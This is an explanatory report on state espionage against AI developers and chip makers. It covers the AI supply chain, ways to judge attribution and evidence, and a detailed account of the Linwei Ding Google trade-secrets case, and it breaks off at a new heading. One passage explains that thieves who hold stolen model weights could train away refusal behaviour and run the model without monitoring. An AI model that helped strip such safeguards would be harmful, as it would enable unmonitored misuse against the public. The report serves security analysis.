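# State espionage and hardware hacking against AI technology: what the evidence shows and how far to trust it

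## What can be taken from an AI developer or chip maker, and how

In state espionage against AI technology, governments or people acting for them try to obtain the knowledge and equipment behind artificial intelligence without the owners' consent. Most targets are companies. Some are frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. Others design or manufacture AI chips, the processors used to train and run these models. Prosecutors, companies, journalists and unnamed officials have accused states, especially China, and people linked to them of stealing chip designs, breaking into chip companies, tampering with servers and cultivating executives.

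Commentators often cite these episodes as proof that foreign states steal, or soon will steal, from frontier AI developers. How well an episode supports that claim depends heavily on what the thieves took and how. A thief can put a copied AI model to use within days, but may get very little value from a copied chip design without a factory to make the chip.

### Model weights and training methods

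A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called its model weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, singles them out because they are the product of everything costly about a model: computing power, training data and the developer's own improvements. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Thieves who copy the weights can run the model without paying to train it, but they also need enough computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of the network that the numbers fit into), which they might infer from the weights themselves. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a word or a piece of one. These prices are old now, but they show how much less it costs to run a stolen model than to train one.

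Running a stolen frontier model still takes servers full of AI chips, because the weights fill terabytes. Their size also helps the defender somewhat, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than a transfer of one document. The thieves get only the version they copied, so they have to steal again if they want a better model that the developer trains later.

Someone who steals good training methods or code can use them in every model they build afterwards. For that reason, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion study from RAND, rates some methods as more valuable, in certain respects, than any single model. The study covers techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as ways of cleaning data, arranging the network, and training a finished model further so that it follows instructions. It cites an estimate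 that between 2012 and 2023 such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Methods are also harder to protect than models, because they exist in code, slides, chat messages and people's heads, and some are short enough to pass on in a conversation.

But a method is useless without chips, data and engineers able to apply it, and it may stop being an advantage within weeks if rivals work it out for themselves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues offer the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of algorithms making up for scarce hardware, but the figures give their claim only mixed support. DeepSeek reported $5.6 million of computing for the final training run of its V3 model, a sum that left out earlier research. Analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

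### From chip design to data centre

The companies that design AI chips usually own no chip factories. Nvidia leads the field, with over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use by late 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research institute. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* describes how engineers set a chip's requirements, turn them into an abstract model of the circuit's logic, and use specialised software to translate that model into a blueprint of the physical circuit. They license some ready-made blocks from other firms. The design therefore exists as files that many of the designer's engineers can open, and outside suppliers may see parts of it. Secrets can leak from the designer or its suppliers. A malicious circuit secretly added to the blueprint would end up in every chip made from it.

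The blueprint then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. The foundry uses light to print circuit patterns onto discs of silicon, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. A foundry holds its customers' blueprints and its own manufacturing know-how, which covers the materials, the machine settings and the long sequence of steps that determine what share of the chips on a disc work.

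Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor so that data reaches it fast enough. TSMC does roughly 90 percent of advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory into one unit, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the supply chain. Memory and packaging seem to have limited the supply of AI chips in 2025 more than making the processors did, though they get less attention. Epoch AI found that the four largest AI chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, by value, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor silicon.

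Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Hewlett Packard build the packaged chips into servers and racks, along with thousands of cheaper parts. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), an accounting study of AI investment, describes this stage as much more difficult to trace than design or fabrication, because of the number of components. That makes tampering a natural concern. A circuit board has room for an extra component, and many people handle it before it is switched on. There are further opportunities for tampering in the data centre, where technicians install the racks and update the firmware, the low-level software built into the equipment. These opportunities are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the hardware or firmware.

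Thieves who steal a chip design still need memory, packaging and a foundry able to make the chip. A design drawn for TSMC's process does not simply transfer to another factory. Even legitimate newcomers struggle with manufacturing. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (2026) acknowledges that leading foundries favour their largest customers and that a low share of working chips can make production uneconomic. Taking the stolen design to TSMC under a new company's name has also become harder. Under a US rule of November 2026, summarised in The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foundry needs a licence to ship certain advanced chips for any designer that lacks approved or authorised status.

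Stolen chip designs can still be useful, probably most of all to a country that already has a chip industry but is some way behind. China has large capacity in older manufacturing processes and a fast-developing design and equipment industry, though *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) still describes it as constrained in several advanced segments. Engineers there could borrow ideas from a stolen design without manufacturing the chip unchanged. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* argues that good design lets a company fall back on older processes and so avoid much of the supply problem.

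Manufacturing know-how would save the same sort of country years of trial and error, and the benefit would last as long as the factory runs, but the country would still need to get the machines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal that depends on being able to monitor chip production, calls the supply chain "hard to clandestinely replicate" but concedes that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips.

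Finished chips contain few secrets that a buyer can readily use, but the buyer can train or run models on them as soon as the servers are up. The buyer cannot make more chips, and so has to keep finding sellers as chips fail and newer generations appear.

### The routes, and which of them are espionage or hacking

News reports tend to conflate several ways of taking AI technology. Hacking means breaking into computers without permission, and espionage means collecting secrets for a state. The first is a method and the second a purpose, so one act can be both, and some acts in this field are neither.

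| Route | What happens | Espionage? | Hacking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider theft | A person misuses access that an employer gave them | If the secrets are meant for a state | Usually not |
| Recruitment by an intelligence service | An officer or go-between wins over an employee or executive, by money, pressure or friendship | Yes | No |
| Network intrusion | An outsider breaks into a company's computers | If the intruder collects for a state | Yes |
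| Hardware tampering | Someone secretly alters equipment to gain access later | If done for a state | The alteration is physical; using it afterwards is hacking |
| Distillation | A developer trains one model on the outputs of another | Not in itself | Not in itself |
| Chip smuggling | A seller moves chips to a buyer whom export rules bar from having them | No | No |

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, shows that espionage can succeed without hacking. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets (commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret) and of economic espionage, which in US law requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded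 more than two thousand pages from Google's network to his personal account while he worked there. The account does not mention recruitment by an intelligence service, and Ding himself applied to a Chinese government talent plan.

Federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company, in October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), prosecutors allege that he used false paperwork and shipments through third countries to send servers worth more than $300 million to China. If the allegation is true, he broke export law without needing to steal a secret or enter anyone's network. Chinese companies could also use such chips lawfully by renting time on them in data centres abroad. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule targets this practice.

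Distillation is also hard to classify as theft. The copier asks a model many questions and trains another model on the answers, without access to the original's weights. The resulting imitation may be good at some things and poor at others. Developers routinely distill their own models to produce cheaper versions. Doing this to a competitor's model can breach the terms of service, and people disagree about whether to call it theft.

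Tampering claims often mention hardware implants and backdoors. A hardware implant is a component or modification secretly added to equipment to give an outsider access. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device or program that someone put there deliberately. An accidental flaw may let an intruder in just as easily, but it is not evidence of tampering.

Whether a network intrusion counts as espionage depends on attribution, the judgement of who carried it out and for whom. The phrase "state-linked" often leaves this unclear, because it can mean that a state directed the intrusion, paid for it, merely benefited from it, or chose to ignore it.

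Specialists worry at least as much about people as about intrusions. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated human intelligence operations against training methods as highly feasible for state attackers at every level of capability. The experts also stressed that employees may reveal information by accident, at conferences or in casual talk. These ratings are informed opinion about what attackers could do and don't measure how often they have done it.

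### Why states care, and where AI safety comes in

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, with the stated aim of slowing China's military modernisation, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. As of late 2026, the rules bar Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Officials may license the older H200 case by case, under conditions in the Federal Register that include capping shipments at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of chips under these licences in its third quarter, then announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping them, The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Two days later, a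 rule on rented computing took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre worldwide that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, puts that amount at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips.

These restrictions give a government whose companies can neither buy nor rent the best chips more reason to tolerate smuggling, to learn how to make the chips, or to get by with fewer of them by using better methods or a model that someone else has trained. This motive makes theft more plausible in general, but it doesn't show that any particular theft took place. The same November rule also removed a January 2025 export control on model weights that had never been enforced, as Holland & Knight's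 *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. Stealing weights remains a crime under other laws.

People concerned with AI safety cite the same episodes because a thief can run stolen weights without the developer's safeguards. A developer that offers a model over the internet can watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts, but only on its own servers. The developer also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is copied with the weights, but thieves can weaken it by training the model further. RAND concludes that abuse "without restrictions or monitoring is eminently feasible" once an attacker has the weights. The developer also can't recall the copy. Someone who fears that a future model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons therefore has reason to care about theft by any country.

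That argument is about weights. Stealing a chip design or smuggling a server does not give anyone a dangerous model, though it may let another state train one sooner. A chip case supports the argument only if whoever went after the chips could also reach a developer's weights and would want to.

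## How to break a report into claims and weigh them

A report that a foreign state has stolen AI technology usually makes several claims at once, and strong evidence for one of them easily passes for evidence of the others. There can be as many as five:

1. Someone took something. Server logs, copies on a suspect's devices or a confession can show this.
2. What they took was valuable. The number of files or gigabytes proves little. Engineers who have read the material can give better evidence, by estimating how long a competitor would need to work it out alone.
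3. A state directed the theft, paid for it or knowingly benefited from it. This takes evidence about the state, such as payments, instructions or an intelligence officer's messages to the thief.
4. The material reached someone who could use it. A copy on the recipient's computers would show this, and so might a product that repeats the original's oddities.
5. The case is evidence about frontier AI developers. That depends on whether the same people could get at a developer's secrets by a similar route, and whether they would want to.

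Each claim needs its own evidence. If police catch an engineer at an airport with his employer's chip blueprints, the blueprints show that he took them, but they don't help establish whether a government sent him.

### How much a state had to do with it

"Attribution" covers several findings. Herbert Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes tracing an intrusion to a machine, to the person at the keyboard, and to the party ultimately responsible. Investigators can succeed at one and fail at the next. Intruders often work through other people's computers, so the machine may belong to another victim. The person at the keyboard may work for a government and still be stealing for himself. Naming the party ultimately responsible also takes legal and political judgement, because someone has to decide how much involvement makes a party responsible.

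In *Beyond Attribution*, Jason Healey (2012) of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, proposed a ten-grade spectrum of state responsibility for cyberattacks. He argued that analysts fixate on identifying the attacking machines when policymakers mostly need to know which government to blame.

| Grade | The government's part in the attack |
|---|---|
| State-prohibited | It helps to stop the attack |
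| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | It cooperates but is unable to stop the attack |
| State-ignored | It knows about the attack and chooses not to act |
| State-encouraged | Outsiders run the attack, and the government encourages them as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Outsiders run the attack with some government support |
| State-coordinated | It coordinates the outsiders, for instance by suggesting details of the operation |
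| State-ordered | It directs outsiders to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Members of its own cyber forces attack outside its control |
| State-executed | Its own cyber forces attack under its control |
| State-integrated | Its own forces and outsiders attack together |

The scale is useful because anyone applying it has to say which grade of state involvement they mean by "state-linked". But Healey wanted to hold governments responsible for major attacks launched from their territory or by their citizens, which takes much less evidence than showing that a government wanted the stolen material. A government that fails to catch a thief may deserve some blame, but its failure is only weak evidence that it would send someone to steal from a frontier AI developer. For judging whether it would, the important boundary is probably the one between encouraging a theft and supporting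 it, where the government starts to put in its own money or effort.

Healey designed the spectrum for cyberattacks, and it has no grade for a state that benefits afterwards. An engineer might steal files on his own initiative and then offer them to a state-owned company, which buys them knowing where they came from. The state then knowingly benefits from a theft it didn't direct. Government grants for returning engineers are harder to classify. A grant looks like payment for stolen files if officials knew the applicant was bringing them, but otherwise it shows only that the government wanted engineers.

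A conviction for economic espionage doesn't show what role the state played either, because the offence depends on what the thief intended or knew. Prosecutors can win such a case, as they did against Linwei Ding, without proving that the foreign government requested or received anything.

### Grading the source apart from the story

Intelligence analysts have long graded a source separately from the information it provides. British naval intelligence devised the usual system, the Admiralty Code, during the Second World War, and NATO uses a version of it. Analysts grade the source on its record, from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), or F if they can't judge its reliability. They grade the information from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), or 6 if they can't judge its truth. For example, an improbable story from a completely reliable source would be graded A5.

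Analysts find it hard to keep the two grades separate. They mostly assign matching pairs such as A1, B2 or C3, which suggests that their opinion of the source decides whether they believe the information. Newspaper readers probably do something similar. Readers should usually give an unnamed official an F, however good the reporter's reasons for trusting that person, because they can't check the official's record. A newspaper's good record doesn't solve this, since even a careful newspaper can accurately report an official's mistaken belief.

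For the conclusions that analysts draw from their sources, US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issues. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) gives each probability term a range:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
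| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These ranges are wider than the words suggest. An agency that calls state direction "likely" may think there is a 45 percent chance that it is wrong.

Confidence is supposed to be separate from probability. It describes the basis for a judgement, including how much source material the analysts have, how good it is and how well they understand the subject. They might judge an event likely but have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on one old report. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence because readers confuse the two.

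Analysts still confuse confidence with probability. A paper written in 2019 and released in 2024 by the National Intelligence University (2024), a US government college for intelligence officers, found that the directive did not define confidence levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. All of them looked mainly at the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Many analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also points out that some combinations of confidence and probability make no sense, such as low confidence that an invasion is almost certain, because a probability near 100 percent leaves no room for doubt about its basis.

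High confidence doesn't guarantee truth. The US intelligence estimate of October 2002 listed Iraq's possession of banned chemical and biological weapons under "High Confidence", according to *J. Explaining Uncertainties*, part of a 2004 congressional report. Searchers did not find those weapons after the invasion.

Directive 203 applies to intelligence agencies. It exempts purely law enforcement information and doesn't bind security companies or newspapers, so "likely" in an indictment or a company's report has no agreed probability range. Public accusations by governments are often vaguer still. *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some of these accusations mentioned evidence and few gave a probability or a confidence level.

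The directive requires analysts to separate the information they hold from their assumptions and judgements, and to consider other explanations for the same information. This is also useful for reports the directive doesn't cover. In a news story, "the files went to an account in Beijing" is information and "the government wanted them" is a judgement. That judgement may rest on an unstated assumption that nobody in Beijing collects such files without official approval.

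### What a second report adds

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence favours a claim. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The numbers in the examples that follow are invented. Suppose a newspaper would publish a certain kind of report in 60 percent of cases where the claim was true and in 20 percent of cases where it was false. The report then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.

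To use the ratio, convert the probability into odds, the chance that the claim is true set against the chance that it is false. Then multiply:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

A claim that starts at 10 percent has odds of 1 to 9. The report's ratio of 3 raises them to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. A second, independent report of the same strength raises them to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. If the second report rests on the same source as the first, its ratio is 1 and the claim stays at 25 percent.

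The starting figure affects the result as much as the evidence does. A reader who started at 30 percent would reach 56 percent after the first report. Two people who agree on how strong a report is can therefore still disagree on how probable the claim is. It helps to choose a starting figure before reading the details, preferably based on how often similar claims have turned out to be true.

The multiplication requires two reports to be independent, meaning that someone who already knew whether the claim was true could not use one report to predict the other. Many pairs fall between full independence and copying. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine reports, gives the exact arithmetic for a simple version of the problem. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying odds becomes adding, an independent report adds its full weight and a verbatim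 copy adds zero. Another agreeing report from the same source adds something in between, and it adds less the more closely the reports depend on each other. If a second newspaper spoke to the same official but also saw a document, its report might deserve a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the claim's probability from 25 to 33 percent.

In circular reporting, several sources repeat one original claim and so appear to confirm it. For example, an official tells a reporter that a state was behind a theft. A member of Congress quotes the article in a letter, a think tank cites the letter, and a security company cites the think tank. A reader who collects all four documents still has only one official's word. The official may later read the security company's report and become more certain, although the report relies on the official's own claim.

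*Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) calls this an echo chamber and recommends checking where each report came from instead of looking for a cleverer formula. It helps to find out who saw the logs, the document or the device first-hand. Two newspapers that each cite "officials" may have spoken to the same person, and two security companies may have analysed the same malware. If nobody can establish that the observers were different, the second report should count for very little.

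Contradictory reports can cancel out. If one has a ratio of 3 and the other has a ratio of 1/3, the claim returns to 10 percent, as if nobody had reported anything. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* notes that many people find this kind of result unsatisfying, and they have a point, because the disagreement is itself a reason to look further. Denials rarely cancel a report exactly. If a company would deny a theft whether or not it had happened, its denial has a ratio of about 1 and barely changes the claim's probability. A denial that includes details outsiders can check deserves more weight.

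The simple formula compares a claim with its opposite, but a case often has three or more possible explanations. *Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (2013) examines applying the formula to each of them in turn. If people assume that the pieces of evidence are independent both when an explanation is true and when it is false, then for each explanation, at most one piece can change its probability. The remedy is to work out how probable the evidence is under each explanation, multiply that by the explanation's starting probability, and rescale the results to total 100 percent.

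Suppose a company suspects a theft, and an investigator starts with a 10 percent chance that a state did it, a 30 percent chance that a private thief did, and a 60 percent chance that there was no theft. The investigator then finds that someone copied design files to an outside account. That finding has a probability of 0.9 under either kind of theft and 0.1 if there was none. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching probability gives 0.09, 0.27 and 0.06. Dividing each product by their sum gives about 21 percent for state theft, 64 percent for private theft and 14 percent for no theft.

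The chance of state theft has doubled, but a private thief is still three times as likely as a state one. Proof of theft doesn't change that ratio unless it includes something a state thief would do and a private thief would not. News stories often miss this and treat a long account of the copying as evidence that a government was responsible.

### From one claim to a chain

Most conclusions that people want to draw from a case need several claims to be true together. Suppose there is a 0.95 probability that someone took something. If they did, there is a 0.4 probability that a state directed the theft, paid for it or knowingly benefited. If both are true, there is a 0.5 probability that the material reached someone who could use it. The probability of all three is

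0.95 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.19.

In Directive 203's terms, the theft is almost certain, but it is very unlikely that a state obtained something usable. The chain left out the value of the material and its relevance to frontier AI developers, and adding them could only lower the figure.

Each number is the probability that a claim is true if the claims before it are true. Multiplying estimates made separately can give a badly wrong result, because the claims are often related. If a state directed the theft, it probably also arranged for someone to receive the material, so 0.5 might be too low once we assume state direction. Ignoring that connection would make the chain of claims look less likely than it is.

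The product also shows where more evidence would help. Certain proof of the theft would raise the product only from 0.19 to 0.20, but evidence that raised the probability of the state's role from 0.4 to 0.8 would double the product to 0.38. Most of the evidence that prosecutors and security companies have tends to be about the theft itself, because it happens on computers they can examine.

### Why the public record errs in both directions

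A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. Publicly known thefts probably over-represent careless thieves and companies that keep good logs. Some victims who notice say nothing because they are embarrassed or fear for their share price and customers. Governments also stay silent, often to protect an informant or a way of intercepting messages. In *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot*, Swan, Haberman and colleagues describe intelligence findings that stayed out of the press for about a year after officials briefed the president.

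The absence of public reports is weak evidence that no theft happened. Suppose that one theft in five becomes public and that nobody ever reports a false one. The public then hears nothing in 80 percent of cases where a theft took place, and in all cases where none did. Hearing nothing therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, which lowers the probability of a theft from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If nine thefts in ten became public, the ratio would be 0.1 and the probability would fall to about 1 percent. Nobody knows the true rate for frontier AI developers. The known cases are a minimum, but estimating the total requires guessing how many thefts go undetected.

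Other pressures lead people to exaggerate the threat. Prosecutors choose their cases and publicise the most serious version of the charges. Security companies sell protection against the intruders they describe. A company that has lost data may prefer to blame a foreign intelligence service, because that sounds more excusable than admitting it neglected a server. AI developers that want tighter export controls benefit from stories of Chinese theft, although chip makers that want to sell to China have a reason to play them down.

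Rival governments have reasons to accuse each other of spying and to keep quiet about their own. A collection of Chinese and American essays from the Carnegie Endowment, a research organisation, has chapters on the legal problems of poorly supported accusations and on why the US government makes its accusations public.

A source with an interest in a claim is more likely to report it when it is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio but doesn't make the report false. If the newspaper report with a ratio of 3 had instead come from someone who would make the accusation in 40 percent of false cases, the ratio would fall to 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and the claim's probability would rise from 10 percent to only 14 percent. The same reasoning gives extra weight to statements that harm the speaker. A chip maker that admits to losing its designs has little reason to invent the loss, though it may still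 be wrong about who took them.

Which of these problems matters most depends on the kind of source.

| Source | What it can establish | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or guilty plea | That the defendant committed the offence as the law defines it | Readers stretch it to cover a state's orders or the later use of the secrets, which the offence may not require |
| Indictment or criminal complaint | What prosecutors allege, and often some of the evidence | It gives one side, and a defendant who stays abroad may never stand trial |
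| Technical report on an intrusion | That someone entered a network, with which tools, and sometimes what they copied | The evidence thins out between the tools and the people who gave the orders, and companies may reuse each other's attributions |
| Examination of suspect hardware | That a particular device contains a particular alteration or flaw | Nobody else gets to examine the device, or the investigators mistake an accidental flaw for a backdoor |
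| AI developer's statement | What the developer saw on its own systems | Outsiders can't inspect the data, and the developer may want something from the government |
| Government's public accusation | That the government is willing to blame a named party | The government withholds the evidence and may choose the moment for political reasons |
| Unnamed officials | That some people in government believe something, or that an investigation exists | Readers can't judge the officials' access or motives, and several outlets may rely on the same few people |
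| Denial by the accused | The accused party's position, and any details that others can check | The accused would probably deny it either way |

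## Reading a court record: the Google chip secrets case

In January 2026, the jury in *United States v. Linwei Ding* convicted the former Google engineer on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August, the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted him of the espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. Both sides have appealed. The case is unusually well documented because prosecutors had to present their evidence in public, Ding's lawyers challenged it, and the judge explained in writing where it fell short.

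### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding, a Chinese national, in 2019 to help develop software for its data centres. He worked with Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and with Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Part of his job was clustering, which means linking thousands of chips to train one model.

Prosecutors sorted the stolen secrets into seven categories. The Department of Justice says they include detailed information about TPU and GPU systems, the software that lets the chips communicate and carry out tasks, the software that coordinates thousands of them, and the SmartNIC, a network card that Google designed to move data quickly inside its AI supercomputers. The *Superseding Indictment* calls one part of this software, the Cluster Management System, the "brain" of Google's data centres because it decides which hardware does which task. The description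 doesn't mention model weights. A company with these documents would still have had to obtain the chips, but it might have saved time getting them to work as one machine.

Published figures for the size of the theft differ widely, mostly because they count different things.

| Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that prosecutors alleged when they first charged Ding, in March 2024 |
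| More than 1,000 files | Separate confidential files that prosecutors alleged in the second indictment, in February 2025 |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors say he transferred |
| 105 documents, 2,425 pages | The part that prosecutors say contained trade secrets |

Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* gives the first two figures along with "more than 2,000 pages", which is probably the 2,425 pages rounded down. The dates of the copying barely changed, so the number of files seems to have doubled because investigators identified more of them. The largest figure is the easiest to misuse. *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*, from the Vietnamese news site Soha, says in its headline that Ding took 14,000 pages of secret AI documents to China, but even prosecutors claimed that only about a sixth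 of those pages contained trade secrets.

### How the copying escaped notice

The Wire China, a news magazine, describes Ding's method from trial evidence. He opened confidential pages on Google's internal website, Moma, and copied text or screenshots into Apple Notes on his work laptop. He then turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his personal Google Drive account. He uploaded 129 files this way on 21 May 2022, and further uploads in June and July brought the total to nearly 600. The uploads continued until spring 2023.

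Google had software that was supposed to catch this. But Matt Linton, a member of its security team, testified that the software relied on labels such as the author's identifier and the folder a document came from, and that copying and pasting removed them. The company's systems also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

Pasting text into a notes program removes such labels whether or not the person wants to hide anything, so the method is weak evidence of intent. Ding had also taken notes about everything since his first day, including a self-help book, and his lawyers said he copied the work documents to remember what he had done at Google. The timing is harder to explain innocently, because he had been at Google for three years before the first upload that prosecutors identified, and he made it in the month he first spoke to the chairman of a Chinese start-up. Bloomberg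 Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

### Rongshu, Zhisuan and the talent programme

The start-up was Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, which worked on data security. Since August 2020, Ding had been in touch with a Chinese recruiter who had put him forward to six companies without much success. In June 2022 Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, offered him a job as chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan ($14,000) a month. Ding accepted without telling Google.

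Two months later Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma and asked him to tell Rongshu's software group about it. Ding said he would rather wait until he was back in China. According to The Wire China, when Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that knowledge wasn't once a person had left the job. Yuan's request is probably the clearest sign in the record that someone in China wanted Google's information. But Yuan was a private businessman, and prosecutors did not show that Ding ever gave him a document.

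By early 2023 the two men were planning a supercomputer for training language models, under the name Zhisuan ("smart computing"). Several large investors turned them down. Ding left Rongshu in late April and applied to MiraclePlus, a private Chinese programme that trains start-up founders and invests in their companies. His application named a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding had set up himself.

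MiraclePlus accepted him, and in October 2023 he registered Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. The date matters because the espionage charges came to depend on what he was planning while he copied the files. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) dates the company's founding to 2022, which would make it look like part of the plan from the start.

Most of the dealings with Chinese state bodies that prosecutors relied on took place in the autumn of 2023. In early November Ding reported that an official of Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had offered to invest 10 million yuan alongside others. He met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing and signed a cooperation agreement with a university research institute in Sichuan. Later that month, at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing, he told investors that he had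 built Google's platform of tens of thousands of chips and would "replicate and upgrade" it for Chinese conditions. His list of prospective customers included Sugon, a state-owned supercomputer maker, and a think tank under China's industry ministry.

Around the start of December, Ding applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district. Chinese governments use such programmes to attract skilled people from abroad, and the FBI has warned that they encourage theft. Ding wrote that he wanted to help China build world-class computing infrastructure. The programme offered funding, so a founder who cared only about money would have written much the same. The application is therefore weak evidence of whether he wanted to help the Chinese state or just wanted its money.

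### How Google found out

Google's security staff nearly caught Ding in early December 2023, when they noticed that he had uploaded 66 files to his personal account. Some files contained information about employees, and the staff suspected that he was leaving and wanted to recruit colleagues. An investigator called him on 8 December. Ding, who was in China, denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. The investigator closed the case. Meanwhile an intern was swiping Ding's badge at the office, at his request, so that he would seem to be at work. Google had both the badge records and his laptop's internet address, which showed that he was in China, but did not compare them.

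Later that month Ding downloaded the files from his cloud account to his personal computer. He resigned on 26 December, with a one-way ticket to Beijing for 7 January. Within days someone outside Google told the company about his presentation in Beijing, and security staff cut off his access within about an hour. Google called in the FBI, whose agents searched his home on 6 January 2024. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but the company had already investigated him without stopping him. Ding gave himself away by advertising his Google experience in public. Someone who copied the same files and kept quiet might well not have been caught.

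### One theft and two offences

US law has two offences for a theft like this, in sections 1831 and 1832 of title 18 of the federal code. They differ mainly in whom the thief expects to benefit.

| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The act | Knowingly stealing, copying or receiving a trade secret without authorisation | The same, for a secret related to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce |
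| Who is to benefit | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent | Anyone other than the owner |
| State of mind about the benefit | The thief intends it or knows it will happen | The thief intends it |
| Kind of benefit | Any kind | Economic |
| Harm to the owner | Not required | The thief intends it or knows it will happen |
| Maximum penalty per count | 15 years and $5 million | 10 years and $250,000 |

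A foreign instrumentality is a body that a foreign government controls, such as some state-owned companies. According to Midpage's *United States v. Liew* (2022), which summarises an appeal ruling in another case, the term is broader in espionage law than in the law on suing foreign states. Prosecutors could therefore try to prove espionage by showing that Ding meant to benefit a state-owned company.

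The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2024) charged Ding only with four counts under section 1832. Prosecutors added the espionage counts in February 2025. Ding asked Judge Chhabria to dismiss those counts, arguing that no government had sponsored the theft and that he had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria refused in June 2025. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, he reasoned that section 1831 requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, and that the benefit can be "reputational, strategic, or tactical" as well as economic.

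Prosecutors therefore had to prove only Ding's intent. Chhabria let the charges proceed because an internal company memo described marketing its services to public universities and city governments. But he already doubted the broader argument that Ding wanted to advance China's national AI plans, and called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the Chinese state "as opposed to benefiting himself".

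### What the jury heard

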